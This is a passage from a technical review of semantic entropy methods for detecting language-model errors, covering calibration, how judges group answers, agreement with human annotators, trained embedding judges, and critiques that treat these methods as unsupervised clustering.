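Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, after writing out their reasoning. For each question, they sampled 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and took the share of answers in the largest class as the model's confidence.

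Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. The similar results for phrases and sentences support the idea that the calibration concerns meaning rather than wording.

Many of the assistants were miscalibrated, typically overconfident. Developers usually make an assistant by training a base model on example conversations and then on people's preferences or other rewards. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reward-based training, because that training no longer minimises the same loss. In one comparison of three models from the same family, the base model and a version trained on examples were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences.

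Written reasoning also caused failures in mathematics. A model usually can't predict its final answer before it has worked through the problem, so the condition for calibration doesn't hold. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but many samples gave other answers. If 30 of 50 samples agree on the right answer, for example, the confidence is only 0.6. Semantic entropy would be high for the same reason, even though the most common answer would be safe to use.

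Nakkiran and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by training small add-ons to five base models so that each model would predict its own distribution of final answers to GSM8K questions, in all three answer styles. The better the add-on's predictions, the better calibrated the original model tended to be. Predictions were worst, and calibration was also poor, when models wrote out their reasoning and when the smallest model answered in sentences.

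They also expect calibration to fail on questions unlike the training data. They name TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, as a likely case, though they didn't test it. The positive result therefore covers base models that answer familiar kinds of questions directly, while most people use assistants that have had further training and often reason before answering.

The experiments also leave the effect of granularity largely open, because they vary the model, its training and its style of answer but use only one collapsing function for each combination of dataset and style. For factual questions answered in sentences, a language model, Qwen3-14B, first reduces each response to a short answer. It is instructed to keep only the most precise part of a place, so "Seattle, Washington" becomes "Seattle", and to leave a bare year as it is, so "1 October 1998" and "1998" remain different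 after this step. The same model is then instructed to judge whether two responses agree on the answer to the question. This instruction doesn't specify whether a year agrees with a full date, so the granularity depends on how Qwen3-14B applies it.

### Fixing the grouping in advance

Dixon argues that researchers should specify such choices before testing anything. The method requires a semantic map, which assigns each possible phrase to one state from a declared list. A phrase that fits none of the states goes into an extra category, and the researcher reports its probability separately. The researcher then uses one set of cases to learn how the grouped probabilities relate to the true probabilities of the states, and checks the result on held-out cases.

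In the patient example, the urgent state has a probability of 0.60 after grouping, but the true probability given the evidence might be 0.51. Grouping combines synonyms but doesn't make the resulting probability accurate, so the method needs the second stage.

Dixon acknowledges that two defensible maps can give different probabilities from the same model output, so the map must stay fixed once testing begins. Otherwise, a researcher could change it after seeing the errors to get the result they wanted. With semantic entropy, they could do this by trying several thresholds or prompts for the judge and reporting the one with the highest AUROC on the test questions.

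Dixon also derives a limit on how much errors in the map can change the state probabilities. Let e be the total probability affected by misplaced phrases and mistakes in calculating their probabilities, and let m be the minimum total probability that the declared states cover. If e is smaller than m, the state probabilities, after rescaling to add up to 1, can be wrong by at most 2e/m in total. With e = 0.03, the limit is 0.075 if the states cover 80% of the probability, but 0.30 if they cover only 20%. Small mistakes can therefore have a larger effect when the list of states misses most of what the model might answer.

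The main experiment used 520 artificial cases for which the true probabilities of three states were known. Two small OpenAI models assessed each case five times. On 100 held-out cases, ranges designed to include the true probabilities 90% of the time did so 94% of the time for one model and 90% for the other. The correlation between the entropy of the models' output and the true entropy was about zero before calibration and 0.74 after.

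This is good evidence that calibration helps, but weak evidence about grouping, because the models had to answer with one of three permitted codes and there were no varied wordings to sort. Dixon says the results don't extend to unrestricted text. The approach also suits a clinic better than trivia, because the same few states apply to every patient, while each trivia question has its own possible answers. For trivia, a researcher would have to state a rule, such as comparing dates only by year, and test whether the judge follows it.

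Declaring the rule early prevents a researcher from choosing it to suit the results, but doesn't make the rule suitable. Dixon warns that repeating the measurement can't reveal a mistaken map, because every repetition contains the same mistake. In the main experiment, variation between repetitions made up less than 2% of the squared error, so averaging more repetitions would have removed very little of it. Likewise, a thousand more answers to the BSkyB question would give a very precise estimate of how often LLaMA 2 leaves out the day, but wouldn't show that the day doesn't matter.

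## How well judges agree with people about sameness of meaning

Researchers have checked whether judges group answers correctly by deciding for themselves which answers mean the same, then comparing their decisions with the judge's. They have done this for single pairs of answers and for whole groupings. Sampling more answers can't show whether the grouping is correct.

### Verdicts on single pairs

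Kuhn and colleagues tested their entailment classifier on answers from an OPT model with 13 billion parameters. They labelled 300 samples from each of two datasets by hand for whether the answers meant the same. The classifier matched their labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA. For CoQA, the main text gives 95.5% and an appendix gives 95.3%. The appendix is probably right, because 286 matches out of 300 is 95.3%, and no whole number of matches gives 95.5%. With 300 samples per dataset, each dataset's figure could be off by two or three percentage points through chance alone, so the difference between the datasets may be noise.

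A high percentage can also be misleading, because most pairs of answers to an easy question mean the same. In the main CoQA experiment, which used a larger OPT model, the classifier sorted ten answers into 1.36 clusters on average. Depending on the sizes of those clusters, a judge that called every pair a match would agree with this grouping on 80% to 96% of pairs. Kuhn and colleagues don't say how they chose the 300 samples or how many meant the same, so 95.3% could be much better than this judge would do, or no better. They released the labelled data, so other researchers can check.

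The classifier did far worse on answers sampled at a temperature of 1.5, where it was right on only 61 of 100 cases. Many of these answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage the question was about. It is hard for a person or a classifier to judge whether two such answers mean the same. This result probably matters less now because current models write more coherently than OPT did, but it shows that a judge's accuracy depends on the answers it compares.

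### The two judges of the 2024 paper

Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 as the judge for sentence-length answers because it agreed well with human raters and led to good detection of confabulations. They report the figures in a supplement, not in the main text.

For the biographies, they chose DeBERTa, with its looser matching rule, because it gave a higher AUROC on the training data than the alternatives. They weren't surprised that a small classifier did well here, since the claims and the new answers were fairly short.

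Agreement with people and a high AUROC are different reasons for choosing a judge. A judge's mistakes can raise the AUROC. For example, if a model words its answers more variably when it is wrong, a judge that often fails to recognize paraphrases will add entropy mainly to the wrong answers. The choice of DeBERTa for biographies is therefore not evidence that it agrees with people better than GPT-3.5 does.

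### Answers compared with a reference

*SePer* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test. The researchers wanted to measure how much retrieved documents help a language model, so they needed a judge that could tell whether an answer means the same as a reference answer. They used EVOUNA, a dataset in which people had made this judgement for the answers of five question-answering systems. The table gives each judge's accuracy, averaged over the five systems. Natural Questions consists of real queries to Google.

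| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 83.9% | 92.0% |
| Entailment classifier (DeBERTa) | 90.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4 | 91.9% | 97.3% |
| People | 96.2% | 99.6% |

Word matching is right 92% of the time on TriviaQA, so most of those comparisons must be easy. The classifier removes about half of the remaining errors there, and GPT-4 removes about two thirds. But Auto-J, a language model trained specifically to evaluate answers, was right only 54% to 73% of the time.

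On Natural Questions, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 95.3% for DPR-FiD, an older system that gives short answers, to 87.0% for Microsoft's BingChat, which tends to give long ones. GPT-4's accuracy varied less, from 94.5% to 90.6%. This suggests that the classifier is less accurate on long answers, although the systems also differ in other ways.

These results don't carry over directly to semantic entropy, because every comparison was with a correct reference answer, usually a short one. To calculate semantic entropy, a judge must also decide whether two wrong answers mean the same thing, and this test included no such pairs.

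### Why accurate verdicts can still give wrong clusters

A judge that gets 92.7% of single verdicts right can produce the right clusters for a much smaller share of questions, because each question needs many verdicts. If the judge's mistakes are independent and equally likely on every pair, the greedy algorithm puts ten differently worded answers with the same meaning into one cluster only 51% of the time. If all ten answers differ in meaning, all 45 verdicts must be right, which happens only 3% of the time. To form perfect clusters for 90% of questions, the judge would need an accuracy of 98.8% in the first case and 99.8% in the second.

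Real samples often repeat the same wording, so fewer separate verdicts are needed. If ten answers use only three wordings, the judge needs only three verdicts, and a judge with 92.7% accuracy gets all three right 80% of the time. But each mistake then affects every answer with the same wording.

Accuracy over pairs also gives too little weight to rare meanings. If nine of ten answers agree and one differs, 36 of the 45 pairs lie within the group of nine. A judge that merges all ten answers is right on 80% of the pairs, yet it lowers the entropy from 0.33 to zero. With 100 answers divided 95 to 5, the same judge would be right on 90% of the pairs.

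### Whole groupings compared with a person's

McCabe and colleagues avoided some of these problems by comparing complete groupings. They used POTATO, a set of 131 questions that each have several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth." GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions, and a human annotator removed duplicates and questions with only one right answer. GPT-4o-mini then answered each question 100 times, and an annotator sorted the answers by meaning. Each question therefore has 4,950 pairs of answers, and the whole set has almost 650,000.

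Three measures show how closely a judge's grouping matches the annotator's. One is pairwise agreement, the share of answer pairs that the judge and the annotator either both group together or both separate.

The Fowlkes–Mallows index ignores pairs that both keep apart. It combines precision, the share of the judge's matches that the annotator also matches, with recall, the share of the annotator's matches that the judge finds:

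FMI = √(precision × recall)

The usual form of normalised mutual information (NMI) divides the variation of information, the distance between groupings introduced earlier, by the sum of the two groupings' entropies and subtracts the result from 1. NMI is 1 when the groupings are identical and 0 when knowing an answer's group in one gives no information about its group in the other.

The measures treat mistakes differently. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" seven times and "Canberra" three times, in varying words. One judge wrongly puts one "Sydney" answer in a separate group, while another merges all ten answers.

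| Judge's mistake | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits off one "Sydney" | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Merges everything | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0 |

When the judge puts every answer in one cluster, the Fowlkes–Mallows index stays fairly high because the judge still finds every true match. Normalized mutual information (NMI) falls to zero, which better reflects the error, since a single cluster removes all the uncertainty that semantic entropy is supposed to measure.

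The next table gives the POTATO results for questions where the annotator found more than one meaning. The embedding judges group answers with DBSCAN at four distance thresholds or with HDBSCAN, a related method that doesn't need a fixed threshold.

| Judge | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Entailment classifier, without the question | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
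| Embeddings, threshold 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, threshold 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Embeddings, threshold 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Embeddings, threshold 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Embeddings, HDBSCAN | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

A different judge comes first on each measure, and the best embedding judges are close to the other two. But the embedding judges' scores depend heavily on their threshold. Loosening it from 0.05 to 0.15 reduces the NMI from 0.71 to 0.27, and someone working with new questions and no human labels wouldn't know which threshold to choose.

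McCabe and colleagues used the classifier for the rest of their work because it performed about as well as GPT-4o-mini and cost less. The two measures that count pairs support this, but the classifier scored 0.08 lower on NMI, which is arguably the most relevant of the three measures because it is built from entropies. Unlike the classifier that Kuhn and colleagues used, this one saw the answers without the question, so its scores may not apply to theirs. GPT-4o-mini may also have been at a disadvantage, because it judged answers that it had written. If it lacked the information that two names refer to the same thing, it might use both names in its answers and then judge those answers to have different meanings.

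The best pairwise agreement was 0.85, so even then the judge and the annotator disagreed on about 740 of the 4,950 pairs for a typical question. That agreement is well below the accuracy that Kuhn and colleagues found. One likely reason is that questions with several right answers produce more distinct meanings, so a judge that labels nearly every pair as the same is right less often.

McCabe and colleagues also report scores for questions on which the annotator put all 100 answers in one group, but these scores are hard to interpret. Under the usual definition, NMI for such a question is 1 if the judge also makes a single group and 0 if it makes more. Loosening the threshold from 0.05 to 0.15 should make a single group more common and so raise the average, but the reported average falls from 0.65 to 0.25. The scores may contain an error or include other questions.

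### Errors that split clusters and errors that merge them

None of these agreement scores shows whether a judge more often separates answers that mean the same or groups answers that mean different things. Hoche and colleagues designed four tests that do, using questions from NQ-Open (a version of Natural Questions) and answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Text matching or a language model, not a person, determined which answers were correct. Each test measures the average similarity a judge assigns to pairs that should either all match or all be kept apart. The last column gives the result for the embedding model they trained for this task.

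| Pairs | Should they match? | Existing judge | Trained embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest correct answers | Yes | Entailment classifier: 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare reference answer | Yes | Entailment classifier: 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | No | General embedding model: 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Correct and incorrect answers with the same ending | No | Answering model's hidden states: 0.87 | 0.35 |

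The first two tests show errors that split clusters, which raises the entropy. In the first, Hoche and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question and paired the shortest correct one with the longest. In the second, they paired a sentence such as "The capital of France is Paris" with "Paris". The general embedding model also did poorly on these pairs, with an average of 0.36, so embeddings can split answers that differ only in form.

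The other two tests show errors that merge clusters and so lower the entropy. In the third test, Llama-3.1-8B rewrote a correct answer to make it false while keeping its structure, for example by crediting *The Origin of Species* to Alfred Wallace instead of Charles Darwin. The general embedding model gave the two answers a high similarity score because nearly all the words were the same.

The fourth test used hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text. Hoche and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of each answer. This state depends heavily on how the answer ends, so "Heath Ledger played the role in the film" and "Jack Nicholson played the role in the film" have very similar hidden states. Such pairs are rare in natural samples. The main text lists 1,000 pairs for every test, but according to the appendix, only 491 questions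 yielded a pair of this kind.

An average similarity limits the possible error rate without determining it. The classifier's score for a pair is the average of its entailment probabilities in the two directions. If these scores average 0.29, at least 42% of the pairs must score below 0.5. Those pairs would fail a rule that requires a probability above 0.5 in each direction.

Some of these failures reflect a different standard of sameness, not a classifier mistake. One long answer in the first test names Darwin as the author and adds that he published the book in 1859. "Charles Darwin" doesn't entail the date, so strict mutual entailment correctly separates the two answers. They match only under factual equivalence, the standard that Hoche and colleagues prefer. The second test is stronger evidence of a mistake, because "The capital of France is Paris" adds nothing to "Paris" given the question.

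The second test also seems to conflict with Dai and colleagues' finding that the same version of DeBERTa was 87% to 97% accurate at comparing answers with references. Both results can be true because Dai and colleagues count one text as entailing another when the classifier's score exceeds a chosen threshold, so a score of 0.27 can be enough if pairs with different meanings score lower. Hoche and colleagues don't report scores for pairs with different meanings, so their tests can't show how many of the splits a lower threshold would repair, or how many false merges it would cause.

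All four tests use extreme cases, so they are better for showing what kinds of mistake a judge makes than how often it makes them. They also favour the trained embedding model, which learned from Llama-3.1-8B's answers to other questions in NQ-Open. Even so, two of its averages are close to the threshold of 0.5 (0.57 for pairs that should match and 0.45 for pairs that shouldn't), so it must get some of these pairs wrong.

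The trained model also learned to match answers only from pairs in which both were correct. Hoche and colleagues claim that it can match wrong answers too, and show that it gives two ways of naming Madrid as the capital of France a similarity of 0.98, about the same as for two ways of naming Paris. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and measuring how consistent a model is when it is wrong requires matching repeated wrong answers.

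### How far people agree with each other

A judge can't be expected to agree with people more than people agree with each other. The human scores that Dai and colleagues report, presumably from people who judged the same answers again, roughly indicate this limit. People matched the dataset's labels 99.6% of the time on TriviaQA but only 96.2% on Natural Questions. GPT-4 scored 91.9% on Natural Questions, which is about eight points below a perfect score but only about four below the human score.

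Kuhn et al. and McCabe et al. each compare their judges with a single set of human labels. When a judge disagrees with the labels, we can't tell from the scores whether the judge was wrong or whether a second person would have agreed with it. People may well disagree more about sampled answers than about references, since they have to decide for themselves whether "1998" and "1 October 1998" mean the same thing.

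The language models in these comparisons, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini, are also much less capable than those available in late 2026. Newer models should miss fewer paraphrases and detect more changed facts. But they won't necessarily agree better with people about the two dates, because that depends on how much detail the annotators were told to require.

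## Whether a different judge detects errors better

A judge that disagrees with people about some pairs of answers may still be good enough for catching errors, as long as entropy is higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Researchers disagree about how much the choice of judge matters. In September 2026, Hoche and colleagues wrote that, according to the 2024 *Nature* paper, switching between ready-made judges brings only limited improvements. They think this is because none of those judges suits the task, and they argue that the judge is the main obstacle to better results. By contrast, *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, from November 2026, reports that removing the entailment classifier loses little.

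### Changing only the judge

Hoche and colleagues ran the most direct test. They took several published uncertainty scores, kept each formula unchanged, and replaced the judge's comparisons with those of an embedding model they had trained. Three text models answered questions from HotpotQA, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, and three models that also accept images answered questions about pictures from ADVQA, OKVQA and VizWiz, for a total of 18 combinations of model and dataset.

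For each question, they sampled 20 answers at temperature 1. They also had the model generate one answer by always picking the most likely token, and Llama-3.1-70B labeled that answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference. The table gives each score's AUROC for predicting these labels, averaged over the 18 combinations.

| Score | Original judge | With original judge | With trained judge |
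|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, weighted | Entailment classifier | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Semantic entropy, discrete | Entailment classifier | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Kernel Language Entropy, heat kernel | Entailment classifier | 0.677 | 0.756 |
| Kernel Language Entropy, Matérn kernel | Entailment classifier | 0.682 | 0.756 |
| Entropy of the similarity matrix | Answering model's hidden states | 0.635 | 0.759 |
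| Entropy of the similarity matrix | General embedding model | 0.679 | 0.759 |
| Token entropy | None | 0.640 | 0.678 |

Semantic entropy improved in all 18 combinations. Across all seven rows, 120 of 126 comparisons improved. The other six did not: three for token entropy on HotpotQA and three for Kernel Language Entropy on ADVQA.

The 126 comparisons are weaker evidence than 126 independent ones would be, because all seven scores use the same questions and labels. One of the scores, token entropy, averages the model's uncertainty over the tokens of a single answer. It doesn't compare answers, and the trained model only weights the tokens. Without token entropy, 105 of the remaining 108 comparisons improved.

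The gain for semantic entropy also varies a great deal between datasets.

| Dataset | Entailment classifier | Trained judge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADVQA | 0.637 | 0.666 | 0.029 |
| VizWiz | 0.644 | 0.675 | 0.031 |
| HotpotQA | 0.674 | 0.725 | 0.051 |
| OKVQA | 0.643 | 0.733 | 0.090 |
| WebQuestions | 0.488 | 0.719 | 0.231 |
| TriviaQA | 0.577 | 0.840 | 0.263 |

TriviaQA and WebQuestions account for about 70% of the average improvement, and the mean gain on the other four datasets is only 0.05. Phi-3.5-mini's AUROC started very low on both, at 0.458 on TriviaQA and 0.436 on WebQuestions with the entailment classifier. An AUROC below 0.5 means entropy tended to be higher when the answer was right. Possibly the model adds more detail when it knows the subject, and the classifier then splits the detailed answers into separate clusters, but Hoche and colleagues didn't test this.

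The formula also affected error detection in this experiment, though less than the judge did. Replacing semantic entropy with the Matérn kernel while keeping the same entailment classifier raised the AUROC by 0.072, compared with 0.116 for replacing the judge and keeping semantic entropy.

The trained judge is also much faster. It reads each of the 20 answers once, whereas an entailment classifier compares up to 190 pairs in both directions. Comparing the answers to one question took the trained judge 0.03 to 0.04 seconds and the classifier 1.1 to 1.2 seconds.

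### How the new judge learned to compare answers

Hoche and colleagues started from sentence-t5-large, a general-purpose embedding model. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer each of 3,160 NQ-Open questions ten times. Qwen2.5-32B then labelled each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference answer. They kept the 1,720 questions that had at least two correct answers and one incorrect answer. The training used none of the test models or test datasets.

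Each training example is a triplet of answers to the same question: two correct answers, called the anchor and the positive, and an incorrect one, called the negative. Training reduces this loss:

loss = max(0, sim(anchor, negative) − sim(anchor, positive) + 0.2)

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. If the anchor has a similarity of 0.9 to the negative and 0.8 to the positive, the loss is 0.3. The loss falls to zero once the anchor's similarity to the positive exceeds its similarity to the negative by at least 0.2.

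To find out which parts of this recipe matter, they retrained the model with different examples and measured the entropy of the similarity matrix.

| Training examples | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (the original embedding model) | 0.679 |
| Pairs of correct answers, no negatives | 0.650 |
| Negatives taken from other questions | 0.705 |
| Negatives taken from the same question | 0.759 |

Negatives from other questions are easy to reject because they are about something else. A wrong answer to the same question shares the topic and often most of the wording, so the model has to learn to detect the part that differs. Training with no negatives left the model worse than before, presumably because it pulled answers together without pushing any apart.

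The version trained without the question still reached 0.742. The original embedding model also took only the answers as input, so training accounts for 0.063 of the 0.080 improvement, and adding the question accounts for the rest.

Most other settings made little difference. Starting from five other embedding models gave scores between 0.750 and 0.759, and changing the margin from 0.2 or changing the learning rate gave scores between 0.749 and 0.765. Discrete semantic entropy stayed above the entailment classifier's 0.612 even with the worst similarity threshold tested.

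### Ready-made embeddings in place of the classifier

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* replaces the entailment classifier with SimCSE, an existing embedding model, which receives the question together with each answer. The K-medoids algorithm then groups the answers into clusters, each centered on one of the answers, and the method tries several numbers of clusters. It rejects a grouping if the answers in any cluster lie too far, on average, from the central one. From the rest, it selects for clusters that are tight and far apart, and it stops adding clusters when another one brings little improvement.

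The researchers tested four older models (Falcon-7B-Instruct, Gemma-7B and two versions of LLaMA 2) on five datasets, sampling ten answers per question at a temperature of 1. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC averaged 0.791 with the new clusters and 0.786 with the entailment classifier. The new method did better in 16 of the 20. Its largest gain was 0.023 and its largest loss was 0.014, while the reported standard deviations of individual scores range from 0.02 to 0.04.

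An average gain of 0.005 is too small to show that embeddings are the better judge, particularly because the comparison favours them. For each combination of model and dataset, the researchers chose the values of two clustering settings that gave the highest AUROC in cross-validation, which requires questions with known answers. The entailment classifier had no comparable tuning. The results do support the conclusion that embeddings can replace the classifier with little loss on these tasks.

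Three of the four losses were on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. A general embedding model may place two answers close together when they differ only in a number, though Gemma-7B showed no loss on SVAMP.

Other comparisons change more than the judge, so they can't isolate its effect. For example, *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) reports better results than strong baselines on SQuAD and TriviaQA. Its method uses a new clustering procedure that combines several signals, but it also rewords the question, so the clustering may account for only part of the improvement.

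### Why the two results are compatible

The two experiments differ most obviously in the length of the answers. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* asked models to answer "as briefly as possible", showed them five examples and stopped them after 50 tokens. Hoche and colleagues set no limit on length or form, because they wanted to see whether a judge could handle natural variation.

This matters because the entailment classifier often fails to match a short answer with a long one, as the diagnostic tests showed. If all the answers are short, it can rarely make that mistake, so a better judge has little to correct. The results on TriviaQA, which both experiments used, fit this explanation. With the entailment classifier, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.767 to 0.791 on the brief answers, but only 0.458 to 0.672 on the unrestricted ones.

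Farquhar and colleagues asked the models for "a single brief but complete sentence", and semantic entropy averaged between 0.78 and 0.81 for each family of models, including Mistral. In the substitution experiment, it averaged 0.586 for Mistral-7B. The datasets and judges also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to answer length alone.

Hoche and colleagues found that the heat-kernel version of Kernel Language Entropy beat semantic entropy by 0.067 with the same classifier. On the brief answers in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, however, it averaged 0.766, 0.020 worse than semantic entropy. The kernel's graded scores may help most when many long answers almost match. An experiment that varied only answer length could test this, but neither paper includes one.

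Ready-made judges may also give similar results because they make similar mistakes. For example, both the entailment classifier and the general embedding model gave low scores to pairs in which one answer was a full sentence and the other was just a name, so replacing one judge with the other wouldn't correct those scores.

But ready-made judges don't always perform alike. Hoche and colleagues calculated the entropy of the similarity matrix with two of them, the answering model's hidden states and the general embedding model. Compared with the hidden states, the embedding model's AUROC was 0.127 higher on TriviaQA and 0.048 lower on WebQuestions. Averages over many datasets can hide such differences, so a finding that switching judges changes little on average is a poor guide to any particular task.

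The original judges in the substitution experiment are one entailment classifier and two types of embedding. The experiment doesn't include a general-purpose language model, although Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge sentence-length answers. A current language model, asked whether two responses give the same answer to the question, might group together many of the long and short answers that the entailment classifier separates. The experiment therefore shows that a small trained model beats the common small judges, but not that every ready-made judge is inadequate.

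### What a higher AUROC proves

A score can have a high AUROC even when the clusters behind it are wrong.

In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, for example, the AUROC matches that of the entailment classifier even though some groupings have to be wrong. Unless all the embeddings are practically identical, the procedure allows only groupings with at least two clusters and fewer clusters than answers. It therefore splits ten answers that all name Paris in two different wordings into at least two clusters, and sorts ten answers with ten different meanings into at most nine.

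*Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy* reports a larger mismatch between clustering success and error detection. On 1,670 exam questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.62 for perplexity, which is based on token probabilities. The study reports that the clustering succeeded on only 30% of the questions, but that semantic entropy was informative even when the clustering was incomplete.

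Better ranking doesn't guarantee better calibration either. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Question Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* argues that the two capture different aspects of uncertainty and that most earlier work neglected calibration. Hoche and colleagues measured both. To measure calibration, they converted each score into a confidence, using a formula fitted on separate questions, and calculated the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For semantic entropy, the trained judge reduced this gap from 0.194 to 0.140. For the heat kernel, it reduced the overall gap only from 0.146 to 0.142 and widened the gap on four of the six datasets, even though the AUROC rose by 0.079.

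Another problem is that the trained judge learned from labels of correct and incorrect answers, so it might match different wordings of a correct answer but not of a wrong one. With such a judge, a model that always names Paris as the capital of France, in two wordings, would have an entropy of 0. If the same model always named Sydney as the capital of Australia, using each of two wordings half the time, its entropy would be 0.69. An accurate judge would give both questions an entropy of 0, so entropy couldn't be used to distinguish the correct answer from the wrong one.

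The biased judge would therefore have the higher AUROC. It would detect an error that semantic entropy is supposed to miss, but only by treating answers that mean the same as different. This might be useful for flagging errors, but it would give a wrong measure of how much the model's answers vary in meaning.

Hoche and colleagues respond to this objection by saying that correctness affects only the choice of triplets. The embedding model never takes a label as input or predicts one, and the loss depends only on similarities between answers. They argue that the model learns whether two answers agree, and that this carries over to wrong answers. Their evidence is the example about France's capital, in which two sentences naming Madrid are about as similar (0.980) as two naming Paris (0.975).

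The argument is reasonable, but one easy pair of each kind is weak evidence for it. The two sentences about Madrid contain the same words in a different order, so a model could match them without understanding what they claim. A harder test would pair "Madrid" with a long sentence that names Madrid and adds other details. The training examples also never pair two wrong answers, so they don't directly teach the model to separate "Sydney" from "Melbourne", which it must do to measure how much another model's guesses vary.

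Another of their tests supports the view that the model compares the facts that answer the question. In 232 correct answers by Mistral-7B to TriviaQA questions, the token that most affected the embedding lay inside the reference answer 72% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a randomly chosen token. But this test, too, used only correct answers.

The comparison of different negatives leaves open whether the trained judge's advantage comes only from the meanings of the answers, because wrong answers to the same question are the best examples both for teaching a model which fact to compare and for teaching it what a wrong answer looks like. Better evidence would come from questions where people judge that all 20 answers mean the same. An accurate judge would give every such question an entropy of 0, so its AUROC across them would be exactly 0.5. If the trained judge scored well above 0.5, part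 of its advantage would have to come from something other than the meanings of the answers.

Some methods deliberately add information from outside the answering model. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* deals with models that repeat the same wrong answer. When a model's own answers agree, other models tend to disagree with it more if it is wrong, so the method adds a term based on answers from a small group of models of similar size. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it measures more than the variation in one model's answers. We can't tell from a higher AUROC alone whether a new judge groups answers better or adds other evidence about which ones are wrong.

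### When language models both group and grade

The labels used to calculate the AUROC often come from a language model too, such as GPT-4 in the 2024 paper. Hoche and colleagues labeled the training answers with one language model and the test answers with another, so that the test labels wouldn't depend on the training labels.

Using one model to label the training answers and another to grade the test answers removes the most direct connection between the labels and the grades, but both models may still apply similar standards. Suppose both accept "1998" when the reference is "1 October 1998". The training labels then count both dates as correct, and the judge learns to treat them as the same answer. On the test questions, the grader accepts either form of date, and the judge assigns low entropy to a mix of the two. The AUROC rises because the judge has learned how much detail the grader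 requires.

This helps predict the grader's decisions, but it becomes a problem if the grader is wrong or a user needs the exact date. The judge and the grader would then make the same mistake, and the test would count it as a success. Hoche and colleagues repeated their evaluation, this time labelling each question by majority vote over the 20 sampled answers. Semantic entropy again improved, from 0.626 to 0.761, so the result doesn't depend on grading a single answer. But a language model still graded the sampled answers, so the check can't reveal a standard that the judge and the grader share.

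Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) call it circular to have one language model score the reliability of another in *Position*, an opinion paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. Kuhn and colleagues (2023) avoided a language-model grader by accepting answers as correct if their word overlap with the reference answer exceeded 0.3. But that cut-off is arbitrary, and Chen and colleagues reproduce a result showing that moving such a cut-off changes how uncertainty methods rank. They recommend testing first on tasks where a program can check the answer, for example by running computer code or comparing the final number in a mathematics problem. For longer texts, they suggest checking each claim separately against search engines and databases.

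These remedies would make the grading more trustworthy, but they wouldn't show that the clusters are right. A program that marks a number as wrong doesn't check whether the judge grouped it with different wrong numbers. Checking that requires a comparison with human groupings, like the one McCabe and colleagues made.

### Whether these methods are only clustering

Chen and colleagues claim in their paper's full title that uncertainty quantification for language models is "just unsupervised clustering", which means sorting data into groups without examples of the correct groups. Semantic entropy does this explicitly. Chen and colleagues extend the description to graph methods, which estimate how many groups the answers form, and to P(True), which asks a model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability it gives to "True". The description fits P(True) poorly, since P(True) needn't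 compare several answers, and they acknowledge that it works differently.

Chen and colleagues' first main conclusion is that these methods measure whether answers agree, so they can't detect a wrong answer that a model repeats. The Oxford papers already acknowledge this limit. The second is that the scores depend on arbitrary settings. In ordinary clustering, a researcher can get different groups from the same data by changing the number of clusters, the measure of distance or the algorithm, and no measure based on the data alone can show which groups are real. Uncertainty scores likewise depend on the number of samples, the temperature, the prompt and the threshold for a match. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work for these effects and don't measure them again.

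Chen and colleagues tested whether three methods pick out the same questions as the most uncertain. Qwen2.5-32B answered questions from QASC, a set of school science questions, and each method ranked the questions by uncertainty. They took the most uncertain 10%, 20% and 30% under each method and calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of questions two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. EigV is the graph method that gives a graded count of clusters. The percentages in brackets give the same overlap as the share of one list that also appears in the other.

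| Methods compared | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and EigV | 0.134 (24%) | 0.166 (28%) | 0.266 (42%) |
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 0.080 (15%) | 0.159 (27%) | 0.229 (37%) |
| EigV and P(True) | 0.224 (37%) | 0.319 (48%) | 0.404 (58%) |
| Expected from random lists | 0.053 (10%) | 0.111 (20%) | 0.176 (30%) |

The overlap between semantic entropy and the other two methods is only a little above chance. This result comes from one model and one dataset, and it compares whole methods, not judges. Semantic entropy and EigV use different formulas, and P(True) has no judge of sameness, so the table can't show how much the lists would change if a researcher replaced only the judge in semantic entropy.

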